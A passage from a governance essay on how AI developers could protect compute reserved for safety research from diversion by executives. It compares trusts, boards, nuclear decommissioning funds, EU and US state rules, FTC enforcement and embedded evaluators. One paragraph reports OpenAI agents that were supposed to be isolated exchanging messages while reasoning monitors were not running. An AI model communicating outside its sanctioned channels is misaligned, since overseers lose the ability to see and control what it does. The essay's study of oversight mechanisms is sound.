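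This is broader than a legality check, because a lawful project can be poor value for money. The propriety standard is the closest parallel to a developer's public pledge, since it covers commitments ministers have made to Parliament. Under a similar rule, a chief executive who wanted to break a published compute pledge would have to instruct the head of compute in writing, with copies to the directors and the internal auditors. The chief executive would still have the power to decide, but could no longer leave a subordinate to take responsibility for the decision.

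A British direction also does not make an unlawful payment lawful or protect it from challenge in court. The accounting officer should try to bring the policy back within the standards as soon as possible and ask whether changed circumstances call for a new direction. If a developer adopted the rule about new directions, an executive who wanted the 2,000 chips for a fourth week would need a second written order.

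### The review of OpenAI's restructuring

The US states of Delaware and California reviewed OpenAI's plan to restructure before it took effect. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and in 2024 the company planned to turn that business into a public benefit corporation. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated in Delaware. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in California.

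Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and finished it just over a year later, with help from outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. She examined whether the safety mission would take priority over the new corporation's financial interests, whether the nonprofit would keep control, and whether it would get fair terms on money and access to technology. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but the company changed the plan after both attorneys general pressed for changes. The timing helped because no investor yet held shares under the first plan, so there was nothing to unwind.

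Both attorneys general then agreed not to object, on certain conditions. When deciding safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns. The nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove those directors, and a safety committee of its board can halt a model's release.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds duties to give notice. The nonprofit must write to Bonta's office at least 21 days before it consents to any of four changes:

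- a change of control of the corporation
- a change to the corporation's mission
- a charter amendment that removes its right to appoint directors or materially reduces its other special rights as a stockholder
- a move of either headquarters out of California

A notice that omits required information does not count as filed. The office can hire experts to review the transaction at the nonprofit's expense. The nonprofit must also give advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority. Delaware receives advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

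None of these notice duties covers compute. OpenAI could move its safety teams' chips to ChatGPT without telling either office beforehand. However, the corporation must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the resources it reasonably needs for its mission, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two disagree. The memorandum lists models, tools and staff as examples of resources, so compute could also count. But those resources would go to the nonprofit, and the teams that lose chips in a diversion would probably work for the corporation.

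The conditions on safety decisions might cover a large cut in safety compute, depending on what counts as a "safety and security issue". The advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. The group has asked OpenAI to publish the wording of the contract that gives the safety committee its right to approve the corporation's actions. Without that wording, outsiders can't tell whether such a cut would need the committee's approval, or whether the committee would even hear about it.

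The corporation's senior managers must also be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter and provide timely information about the corporation's operations. His staff could ask at those meetings how much compute the safety teams had received. They would learn of a cut only after it happened, but the corporation might hesitate to make one if it expected the question.

The attorneys general had leverage that a reviewer of compute would lack. OpenAI wanted to complete a major transaction, so it had a strong reason to avoid their objection, but it needs no such clearance to change a compute quota. The attorneys general also depended on OpenAI for the facts. California agreed not to object on the assumption that the company had left out nothing material.

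Their agreement did not prevent others from challenging the restructuring either. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), Elon Musk's lawyer said the attorneys general could not "sanitize" unlawful conduct through a "hastily arranged deal". The complaint about haste is hard to reconcile with a review that took a year. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain still considered the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but a substantial improvement on the first plan.

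### What a written refusal is worth

None of these four procedures covers a developer's reallocation of its own compute. A company that wanted a check on such moves would have to adapt parts of them.

| Procedure | Rules applied | Reviewer | Trigger | If the reviewer objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts framework (a proposal) | Two standards, on force and profiling | Seven senior employees | A contract that might breach a standard | The contract waits for a correction or a written override |
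| US advance decision | The law governing the payment | The Comptroller General | A request from an official or agency head | An official who certifies anyway risks having to repay the money |
| British direction | Four spending standards | The department's accounting officer | A proposal that fails a standard | The minister can order it in writing, and Parliament normally finds out |
| Attorneys general's review | Charity law and OpenAI's mission | Two state officials | A planned restructuring | The company changes its plan or risks a legal fight |

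The most obvious drawback is delay, but the British procedure shows that a check can be quick. A minister may give a direction orally if written confirmation follows promptly. A chief executive could likewise authorise the loan of 2,000 chips within an hour. At that speed, a director who disagreed would have little time to object before the safety teams lost their chips.

Lawyers who depend on management are harder to guard against. A general counsel under pressure could describe the loan as routine capacity management and find a clause that allows it. The administrator's right to consult an outside lawyer would help, as long as the directors paid that lawyer and saw the advice. Company lawyers also have to be more careful with strained interpretations if the directors will read them.

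A legal check can be useless if the developer's policy is vague, and it can also encourage developers to write vague policies. A developer that knows a reviewer will hold it to 10,000 chips has a reason to promise "sufficient" compute instead. The reviewer should then be free to report that the policy neither permits nor forbids a proposed cut, so that directors at least know the policy doesn't protect the compute.

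Despite these drawbacks, the company gets a dated document that names the rule and the person who chose to break it. There is little evidence on how much this deters anyone. The British government published no directions from 2011 to 2014, and its *Ministerial Directions* collection has entries for every later year except 2017. A year with no published directions could mean that ministers dropped their worst proposals, that accounting officers were reluctant to ask for directions, or that the directions were confidential. *Ministerial Powers* (Murray, 2026), a Treasury minister's answer to a parliamentary question, confirmed that the government does not publish information on confidential directions.

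OpenAI's 20 percent pledge suggests that a written finding could be useful even if it deterred nobody. A reviewer could have compared the superalignment team's quarterly budgets with the pledge only if OpenAI had explained in 2023 how it calculated the 20 percent. If OpenAI had chosen equal yearly amounts, the reviewer would have objected to an allocation of 1 or 2 percent, and an executive would have had to sign an override. If it had chosen to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, the reviewer might have approved the budget. With a written finding, the researchers could have planned smaller experiments or left sooner, and the senators who wrote to Altman in 2024 could have asked for the document.

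## Boards, trusts and reserves outside management's control

Directors can use the written record of an override to see who broke which rule, but recovering the diverted chips requires a reader who can reverse the decision without losing their own position. Anthropic has a trust outside management that might do this, and OpenAI has a charitable foundation. A developer could also put part of its safety budget where management can't spend it, as American nuclear operators do with the money for dismantling their plants.

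### Anthropic's share classes

The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 divides control of the company among five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | One per share, together 49.9 percent of the general vote |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote |
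| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote |

The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal, and the general vote fills the other three seats. Before the listing, common stockholders elected two of those three directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred stockholders elected the third, Yasmin Razavi (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Investors no longer fill any seat alone. If the founders agree, they can fill all three seats with their 50.1 percent of the vote.

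Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can't direct it alone. Any four founders can direct all of its votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, although some decisions need a larger majority. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

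Suppose Anthropic had a chip reservation like the one in the earlier illustration, and its executives lent 2,000 of the 10,000 chips to a late training run. The four Class T directors could outvote the other three and order the chips returned. A board majority could also replace a chief executive who refused. The trust could do neither. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that it also gives them no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. The trustees could replace directors who ignored the loan, but probably not within three weeks, so their power is better suited to correcting years of neglect than to stopping a single loan.

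The trust also has to keep its board seats filled. In early October 2026 one of its four seats was vacant, according to loops, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie. If the board had split over whether to lend out chips reserved for safety work, he could have cast the deciding vote on his own management's decision.

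Trustees may not hear about a loan. The trust's outside lawyers wrote in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that trustees receive advance notice of certain key actions by the board, but a manager who edits a quota is not acting for the board. The directors are more likely to hear, because the board has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* The trust had elected both. Neither could be expected to read scheduler logs, so they would depend on an auditor or an employee to tell them that the reservation had fallen to 8,000.

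The trust and the founders vote mainly on who sits on the board, and none of these voting rights covers a safety budget. Four Class T directors could adopt a minimum budget for safety research, but a later board majority could repeal it.

### How the trust can be overruled

In June 2026, before the listing, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had raised the same concern earlier, quoting the trust's lawyers, who called the stockholders' power to amend it "a kind of failsafe". The company's charter did not grant the power, since it let the trust's share become ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. From this, loops inferred that the means of removing the trust must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

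The new share classes change who can use such a failsafe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust is more secure than it was in June against outside investors who want less spending on safety, because they can't remove it by themselves. But it would be less secure against the founders, who include the chief executive and the president. The trust is supposed to check their decisions, and they could remove it with the employees' support.

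Employees might refuse, since some work on safety and many joined because of the company's stated purpose. But they also own shares, and a long dispute with the trust over a delayed model could cost them a lot of money.

The founders' control can end. According to Libnanews, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The trust would keep its seats, and Class A holders would fill the rest. The Standard reports that the board would also divide into three groups with three-year terms, so investors couldn't replace all of their directors in one year.

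### The arguments over Anthropic's design

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* starts from a weakness in public benefit corporation law, under which directors weigh the public's interests but are not answerable to the public. In an ordinary public benefit corporation, only stockholders elect directors, so they can vote out a director who favours the public too often. At Anthropic, trustees with no financial interest in the company can keep such a director in place.

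The case for the founders' share is similar. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests. On this view, impatient stockholders are the main threat to a safety budget, and the founders can ignore them. The postponement of the company's next model in November 2026 is some evidence that they will do so.

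The design offers much less protection if the founders themselves want the chips. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident in its systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The prospectus was more cautiously worded. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. If Amodei changed his mind about the promise, the trust could respond only through the directors.

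Mowshowitz also argues that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. The backgrounds of the directors it had elected by October give his argument some support, since they were a drug company's chief executive, a founder of Netflix and a former White House official. Their backgrounds would matter little if the policy guaranteed a fixed allocation of chips, but they matter more when it promises only "sufficient" resources.

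Critics can also point to the nominating committee, which proposes candidates for the board. Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from having an independent committee because the trust elects most of the directors, and the company has used the exemption to give its president, Daniela Amodei, a seat on the committee. The trust can still choose its own directors, but the board's independence would be more credible if an executive did not help find its members.

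### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and removes the corporation's directors. It doesn't share that power with the company's founders or employees, so its position is formally stronger than that of Anthropic's trust. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, reviews how the corporation develops and releases models.

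Kolter testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said that many other requests for information or data had also held up a release, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, notes that the public still does not know when or why the committee acted.

The committee can halt a release or require other measures that reduce risk, but nothing made public gives it a right to assign chips or set a budget. It may still be able to influence both. If it refused to approve a model until the safety teams had finished their experiments, management would have to find the chips or wait. The three-week loan in the illustration was worth about $2 million of compute, and delaying a major model by a week would probably cost far more. The committee could also require monitoring of a certain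 kind of training run, and the company would then have to supply compute for the monitoring.

Neither method protects research that no release depends on. OpenAI's superalignment team was working on systems that did not yet exist, so a committee that could only hold back the next model would have had little leverage to protect the team. Whether the committee could object directly to a cut in such research depends on OpenAI's unpublished definition of safety and security.

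The committee can act only on what it knows. In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI team noticed that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages. On 27 June, staff who had linked suspicious activity to an evaluation advised that it did not need to be stopped. Monitors that read the models' written reasoning did not run on those evaluations. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. If nobody did, the committee could just as easily have been unaware that compute for monitors had not been allocated.

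Part-time directors need staff to find such things out. The group found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to oversee the corporation, although it had hired people to make grants. The foundation still had no chief executive in September 2026. The corporation has a duty to supply the foundation with resources, so the committee could ask it for a few auditors with access to the scheduler, a request small enough to be hard to refuse.

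The foundation is also less independent than its legal powers suggest. In September, every member of its board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board, so a director who had approved the company's budget would be reviewing the same budget for the foundation. The agreement with the attorneys general required a second director who sits only on the foundation's board by late October, and ten months after the restructuring OpenAI had not named one. Instead it had added two people to both boards who run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, which gives them some reason to prefer faster service to slower safety research.

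A public listing could bring further changes. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's appointment rights and the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing. If OpenAI's structure makes a sale at a good price difficult, one critic quoted by Fortune would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify their agreement. The paper Fortune was reporting on judged Anthropic's model better than OpenAI's, even though investors have the power to end Anthropic's trust.

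### A company with neither

Meta has no trust or foundation above its board. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, is chairman and chief executive and controls a majority of the stockholder votes. He could quickly reverse a cut in safety compute, but nobody could remove him for making one. He could also vote out any directors who objected.

Stockholders can't force management to act on their complaints. The Straits Times reports that Meta spent years resisting activists who tried to raise children's safety at annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue.

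| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reverse a cut in safety compute | Management or a board majority | Management or the corporation's board; the safety committee only indirectly | Zuckerberg |
| Who can remove them | The trust removes four directors; the general vote decides the other three seats | The foundation | Nobody against his will |
| What outsiders to management learn | Trustees get notice of certain board actions; directors get what staff report | The committee gets what it asks for and what staff report | Directors get what staff report |

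All of these arrangements leave the chips with management until someone objects. A safety reserve can instead require management to ask permission before using the resource.

### How nuclear decommissioning trusts work

A nuclear plant's owner has to pay for dismantling it after it stops earning money. An operator in financial trouble would be tempted to spend the dismantling money first. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, therefore requires financial assurance for the cost, and most operators provide it by building up a trust fund over the plant's life.

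The rules, in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, require the operator to keep the fund separate from its own assets and outside its administrative control. They are strictest for operators that sell power at market prices, because those operators can't count on a state regulator to raise prices if the fund runs short. These operators may not direct the fund's daily investments. The fund may not buy their securities or those of other reactor owners, except through index funds or other broad funds, because those securities would lose value just when the owner was least able to make up a shortfall.

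The operator can withdraw money for decommissioning in stages. Suppose the NRC's formula puts the minimum cost for a plant at $500 million. The operator may spend 3 percent of that, or $15 million, on planning. After the plant has closed for good and the NRC has had the operator's decommissioning report for 90 days, the operator may spend another 20 percent, or $100 million. To spend more, it must first submit a detailed cost estimate for the site. Each withdrawal must pay for legitimate decommissioning work and leave enough to keep the reactor in safe storage if something unexpected happens.

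Apart from these withdrawals and the fund's own running costs, the trustee can't pay out anything until 30 working days after the NRC receives written notice, and can't make the payment if the NRC objects within that time. A market-price operator must give the same notice before making a material change to the trust agreement, so it can't change the fund's purpose and then spend the money without first notifying the NRC. The operator also reports on the fund at least every two years while the plant runs, and every year after it closes.

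These rules avoid several of the problems with compute quotas. An executive can't move the money with an edit, the notice arrives before the payment, and the person who can object doesn't work for the operator. But people can still disagree about what the money is for. The NRC's definition of decommissioning excludes looking after spent fuel, yet in 2015 the NRC gave the owner of Vermont Yankee, a closed plant, an exemption to use its decommissioning fund for that, over the state of Vermont's objections. This was not diversion, because the owner asked openly and the regulator agreed. But it shows that requiring a regulator's consent protects a fund's original purpose only while the regulator is willing to defend it.

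AI safety would be harder to fund in this way. An engineer can estimate what it costs to remove a reactor and measure the radioactivity left on the site, but nobody can say when safety research on a model is complete. A plant also closes once, on a date its owner can usually predict, while a developer might need its reserve several times in a year, at a day's notice.

### Whether compute can be held in reserve

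A trustee can't save unused chip-hours the way it can hold dollars for thirty years. If 5,000 chips sit idle for a week in case a safety team needs them, the company loses 840,000 chip-hours and has no extra compute the following week. A compute reserve therefore has to be a claim on future chip-hours. The developer could give a trustee money, a contract for capacity, or chips.

#### Money

Money is the easiest of these to protect, since banks and trustees already know how to hold it, but it may not buy enough computing when it is needed. At a hypothetical $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, enough to run about 5,700 chips for a year. If an emergency comes when every developer wants more chips and the price has doubled, the same fund buys half as much. The trustee may also find no chips available at short notice. Over a longer period, the price of computing may fall,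 because newer chips do more work for each dollar.

Cash would suit needs that can wait a few months, such as grants to outside researchers or salaries for a new team, but it would do little for a monitoring team that needs chips immediately.

#### Contracted capacity

The trustee could instead sign a contract with a cloud company for 5,000 chips over three years, which would cost about $263 million at the same price. As the account holder, the trustee would give the cloud company its instructions, so the developer's executives could not reassign the chips by editing their own scheduler. When the safety teams had no work for the chips, the trustee could rent them out for jobs that it could stop at short notice, including the developer's own, and return the rent to the fund.

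Chips reserved for a trustee at a cloud company seem the most practical form of reserve for urgent needs. The contract should require the developer to pay in advance or give the trustee a bank guarantee, because a developer that pays monthly can threaten to stop. It should also forbid the cloud company from moving the trustee's chips to a larger customer during a shortage, since that customer might be the developer itself.

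#### A separately owned cluster

A trust with its own chips and data centre would be the hardest for management to interfere with, but also the most expensive to run. It would need power, cooling, security and engineers, and its chips would fall behind the developer's within a few years. If it kept replacing them, it would become a small computing company with its own reasons to seek paying customers.

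A trust that owns or rents chips still needs a model to run on them. Much safety research requires the weights of the newest model, and the developer can refuse to copy them to outside machines, sometimes for good security reasons. Management could leave the reserve intact and still make it useless by withholding the weights or the researchers who know how to use them. The trust agreement would have to include access to models and staff as well as chips, perhaps in a secure part of a data centre that the developer already uses.

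#### Keeping the reserve additional

A reserve can also fail if management offsets it by cutting the safety teams' internal quota. Suppose the safety teams have 10,000 chips inside the company and the trustee supplies another 5,000. Management could cut the internal quota to 5,000. The safety teams would still have 10,000 chips, and management would have gained 5,000 for training, even though the trustee had followed every rule. The trust agreement could prevent this by requiring the company to replace any chips it takes from the internal quota while the reserve is in use. An auditor would have to check the quota as well as the reserve.

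Someone must also be notified of withdrawals for purposes other than safety and have the right to object. Anthropic's trustees are an obvious choice because they have no financial interest in the company, but if founders and employees can overrule them, requiring their consent would not reliably protect the reserve. OpenAI's safety committee already has a duty to the mission, though most of its members also sit on the corporation's board. A separate trustee, under an agreement that neither management nor stockholders could amend, would be better placed than either group. The notice period of 30 working days should apply only to non-safety withdrawals, because about six weeks is far too long for a safety team to wait in an emergency.

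### Philanthropic pledges

Three large charitable commitments at Anthropic and OpenAI guarantee no compute for the developers' own safety teams, although they resemble safety reserves in setting resources aside for the public good. The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, the company's 5 percent share fund, is philanthropic. Anthropic's co-founders have separately pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times. The OpenAI Foundation holds a stake worth close to $200 billion, which is meant to pay for its grants. All three could finance valuable work, perhaps including some on AI safety.

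Their timing and value also make them unsuitable as a safety reserve. A charity spends its money when it finds good projects, which may not be when a safety team needs chips because a model is behaving unexpectedly. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 34 percent on their first day of trading, and they could fall as quickly after a serious accident, when the company would most need a reserve. For much the same reason, the nuclear rules forbid the fund of an operator that sells at market prices from buying that operator's own securities.

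A developer could turn part of such a pledge into a safety reserve by restricting that part to the safety of its own models, selling the shares for cash or contracted capacity, and giving a trustee the right to refuse any other use. It would also have to accept that the money might go unspent for years while worthy charities asked for it.

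## What outside regulators can require and see

A safety reserve protects chips only if a developer agrees to set one up, but a law can also bind unwilling developers. A law could give a regulator the power to require adequate safety resources, require disclosure, carry out inspections, and forbid a decision. Existing laws combine these powers in different ways.

In the example of the late training run, an executive borrows 2,000 of the 10,000 chips that the board reserved for safety research. The table shows what regulators could do about the loan with each power and where that power existed in late 2026.

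| Power | What a regulator could do about the loan | Where the power exists |
|---|---|---|
| Require resources | Object that 8,000 chips are too few for the work | European Union, indirectly, through a voluntary code |
| Require disclosure | Learn of the loan, if it falls within a required report | European Union and California; New York from January 2027 |
| Inspect | Demand the scheduler's log and ask what the jobs did | European Union, and the US Federal Trade Commission when it suspects deception |
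| Forbid | Stop the training run or the later release | European Union, for models on the market |

### The European resource measure

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Under Article 55, these companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article sets no budget for this work. A voluntary code gives more detail, and its Commitment 8 covers responsibilities and resources.

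Measure 8.2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits developers that sign it to having their management body oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for managing systemic risk. These resources include staff, money, access to information, and "computational resources", and they must be appropriate to the risks from the developer's models. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, so a developer with more dangerous models should provide more. The measure gives no amount or percentage for any resource, so a reader cannot tell from the text whether 8,000 chips, for example, are enough.

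Measure 8.1 assigns four kinds of responsibility to the people entitled to these resources. A board committee or another independent body oversees risk management. Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors those executives and may not run research or product development. A head of internal audit or someone similar tells the board whether the arrangements work. A developer can meet the measure in other ways, but one that follows this model is presumed to comply.

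This division would make it harder for one executive to control both a training run and the resources for checking it. But the executive who wants the 2,000 chips may also be a risk owner, so giving him more resources could count towards Measure 8.2. Gomez and colleagues also note that the Code lets each company decide how to organise its assurance. In December 2025 they found little evidence that outside assurance covered governance of the whole company as well as technical matters, such as a model's dangerous abilities.

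Long-term research has weaker protection because Measure 8.2 concerns risks from the developer's own models. A developer could cut all its research on future systems and still argue that it had complied.

The Code is more specific about evaluations. Teams that test a model must have "adequate compute budgets", including enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. They also need enough staff, engineering support and time, which the Code suggests should be at least 20 business days for most evaluations. An outsider could check some of this without choosing a percentage. For example, comparing a team's test plan with its available chips could reveal that it planned to run each test three times but had enough chips for only one attempt.

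### From the Code to a fine

Breaking the Code does not in itself breach the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show that they comply with the Act by other means. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance. The Act does not prohibit giving a risk team too few chips, so if a signatory did this, the Commission would have to show that the company had failed in a duty under the Act, for example by assessing a serious risk badly. The shortage would help to explain that failure.

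The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. The Commission can also fine a company for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. A developer that relabelled product work as safety work in such a reply would risk a fine even if it had no duty to devote a particular share of its resources to safety.

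The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate models, and *Article 93* lets it request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also request measures to reduce risk, but only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. If it requested more monitoring, the company would have to find the compute. None of this would happen within the three weeks of the loan.

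Developers that follow the Code also send the Commission's AI Office a report when they put a model on the market, without waiting for a request. The report describes the resources of the teams that evaluated the model. Developers usually update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They also keep a record of "key decisions" in managing systemic risk, which the office can ask to see. A large cut in safety compute may count as a key decision, though the Code sets no minimum size.

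The AI Office needs staff who can understand these records. When the Code came out, its independent chairs urged the Commission to increase the office's safety unit to 100 staff, in a statement that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They expected the rules on systemic risk to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, so a unit of 100 could assign several people to each. Those staff would need to know how the company's scheduler works, and the chairs warned that the Commission's hiring rules put it at a disadvantage in competing for such people.

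### Published frameworks in California and New York

American states rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies its main duties to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company uses outside assessors and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework's procedures. The company must review the framework every year and publish any materially changed version, with its reasons, within 30 days of the change.

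Under SB 53, regulators can enforce promises the developer writes itself. If a framework reserved 10,000 chips for safety research, lending out 2,000 without the required approval could break the law. A promise of only "sufficient" resources would be much harder to enforce. The company could also lower the reservation and explain its reasons within 30 days, so a three-week loan could end before the explanation was due.

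Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which can be up to $1 million per violation. A developer that cared only about money might accept a $1 million penalty for a loan worth about $2 million, although it would also have to consider the publicity and the possibility of several violations.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's law. Like that law, it requires large developers to publish a framework. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires developers to devote a minimum share of compute or money to safety.

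Neither California nor New York requires an annual outside audit of that spending. California requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require them to hire any. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 proposal for a federal law, describes regular risk reports and independent evaluators as going beyond what the two states already require.

When companies write the rules that the state enforces, they can make those rules weaker than their voluntary commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists critics' complaints that this framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. A developer that promised safety compute only in its voluntary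 policy could break that promise without breaching the framework that the state enforces.

SB 53 partly covers that gap by prohibiting developers from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk. The law makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that told reporters its safety teams had 10,000 chips when it knew they had 8,000 would have trouble relying on that exception.

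### False claims as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices throughout the United States, whether or not a law mentions AI. Under the policy it has followed since 1983, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

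Regulators can most easily pursue a claim about safety spending when it states a checkable fact. Suppose a developer's sales page says that 10 percent of its compute went to safety research last year, when the true figure was 4 percent. A bank or hospital comparing suppliers could reasonably rely on that false claim. If the company reached 10 percent by counting its filters for abusive requests as safety research, the figure might be defensible under some definition but still mislead readers who didn't know the filters were included. A claim to invest "heavily" in safety would probably be too vague to pursue.

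A promise about the future is a more difficult case, because a company can intend to keep it and later change its mind. But the FTC has often acted against companies that broke published promises about privacy. In 2011 Facebook settled charges that it had told users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly allowed others to see it. By analogy, a developer that abandons a compute pledge but leaves it on its website is still making a claim to customers.

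To act against OpenAI over its 20 percent pledge, the FTC would first have to settle what the wording meant and then show that the pledge mattered to customers, although its most likely audience was researchers considering a job. OpenAI's later letter to senators was not addressed to customers either. The Securities and Exchange Commission would handle a false figure in a share prospectus, because the figure would mislead investors.

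The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook's settlement, for example, required outside assessments of its privacy practices every two years for 20 years, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. A similar settlement with an AI developer could require outside audits of its claims about compute. It would not normally require the company to return the diverted chips to safety work, because spending nothing on safety is not deceptive if the company makes no claims about it.

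### Chip and cloud records

An investigator who doubts a developer's compute figures can start with its chip records. Purchase orders, leases and data-centre inventories show how many chips a company controls and how fast they are, which sets an upper limit on its compute. A developer with 100,000 chips has at most 16.8 million chip-hours a week, so it can't have spent 20 million on safety research in that time. Chip records can't establish whether a claim of 2 million is true.

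Cloud companies can give regulators information about how developers use rented chips. They track how many chips each customer rents and for how long, because they need this for billing. They can often also measure electricity use and traffic between machines without reading the customer's code. The traffic differs by type of work. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data in a regular rhythm for weeks. Traffic from serving users rises and falls with the working day, while small experiments start and stop independently.

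The loan might be visible in such data, since 2,000 chips would leave hundreds of small jobs and join one large one. A regulator that received the data every week could ask the developer for an explanation while the chips were still on loan. The patterns are not conclusive, however, because a model being trained by trial and error spends much of its time producing answers, which is the same kind of computing used for serving customers and for monitoring. A developer that uses several cloud companies and its own data centres would also have to provide matching records from all of them, or it could move work to places the records didn't cover.

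Cloud data show even less about what compute is used for. Suppose one team trains a model to admit its mistakes and another trains a model of the same size to write better advertisements. The two jobs can use the same number of chips for the same number of hours and produce almost identical traffic.

### Evaluators inside the company

To learn a job's purpose, someone has to read its code or ask the people who requested it. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a developer with nearly an employee's access, could do both. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators and said it would give them desks, access badges and company laptops, according to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*. OpenAI made the same commitment soon after.

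An evaluator working inside the developer could compare the board's policy with the scheduler's settings, follow a sample of jobs from request to result, and ask the head of safety whether her teams had been waiting for chips. An evaluator who could see approvals as they arrived might discover the loan of compute on the day it began. The evaluator could not stop the loan, but could report it to the directors or, if the agreement allowed, to a regulator.

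A review of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, shows the value and limits of inside access. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, which outsiders could not have measured from published information. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Tech Trenches' critical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker*, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

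An evaluator of compute could limit what competitors learn by publishing only a narrow conclusion, such as that safety research received at least 5 percent of chip-hours in every quarter. The evaluator would still need full access to reach that conclusion, and Mowshowitz believes developers have not provided the employee-like access they promised. He accepts that developers are doing useful things, but says that protecting their intellectual property makes full access expensive and annoying.

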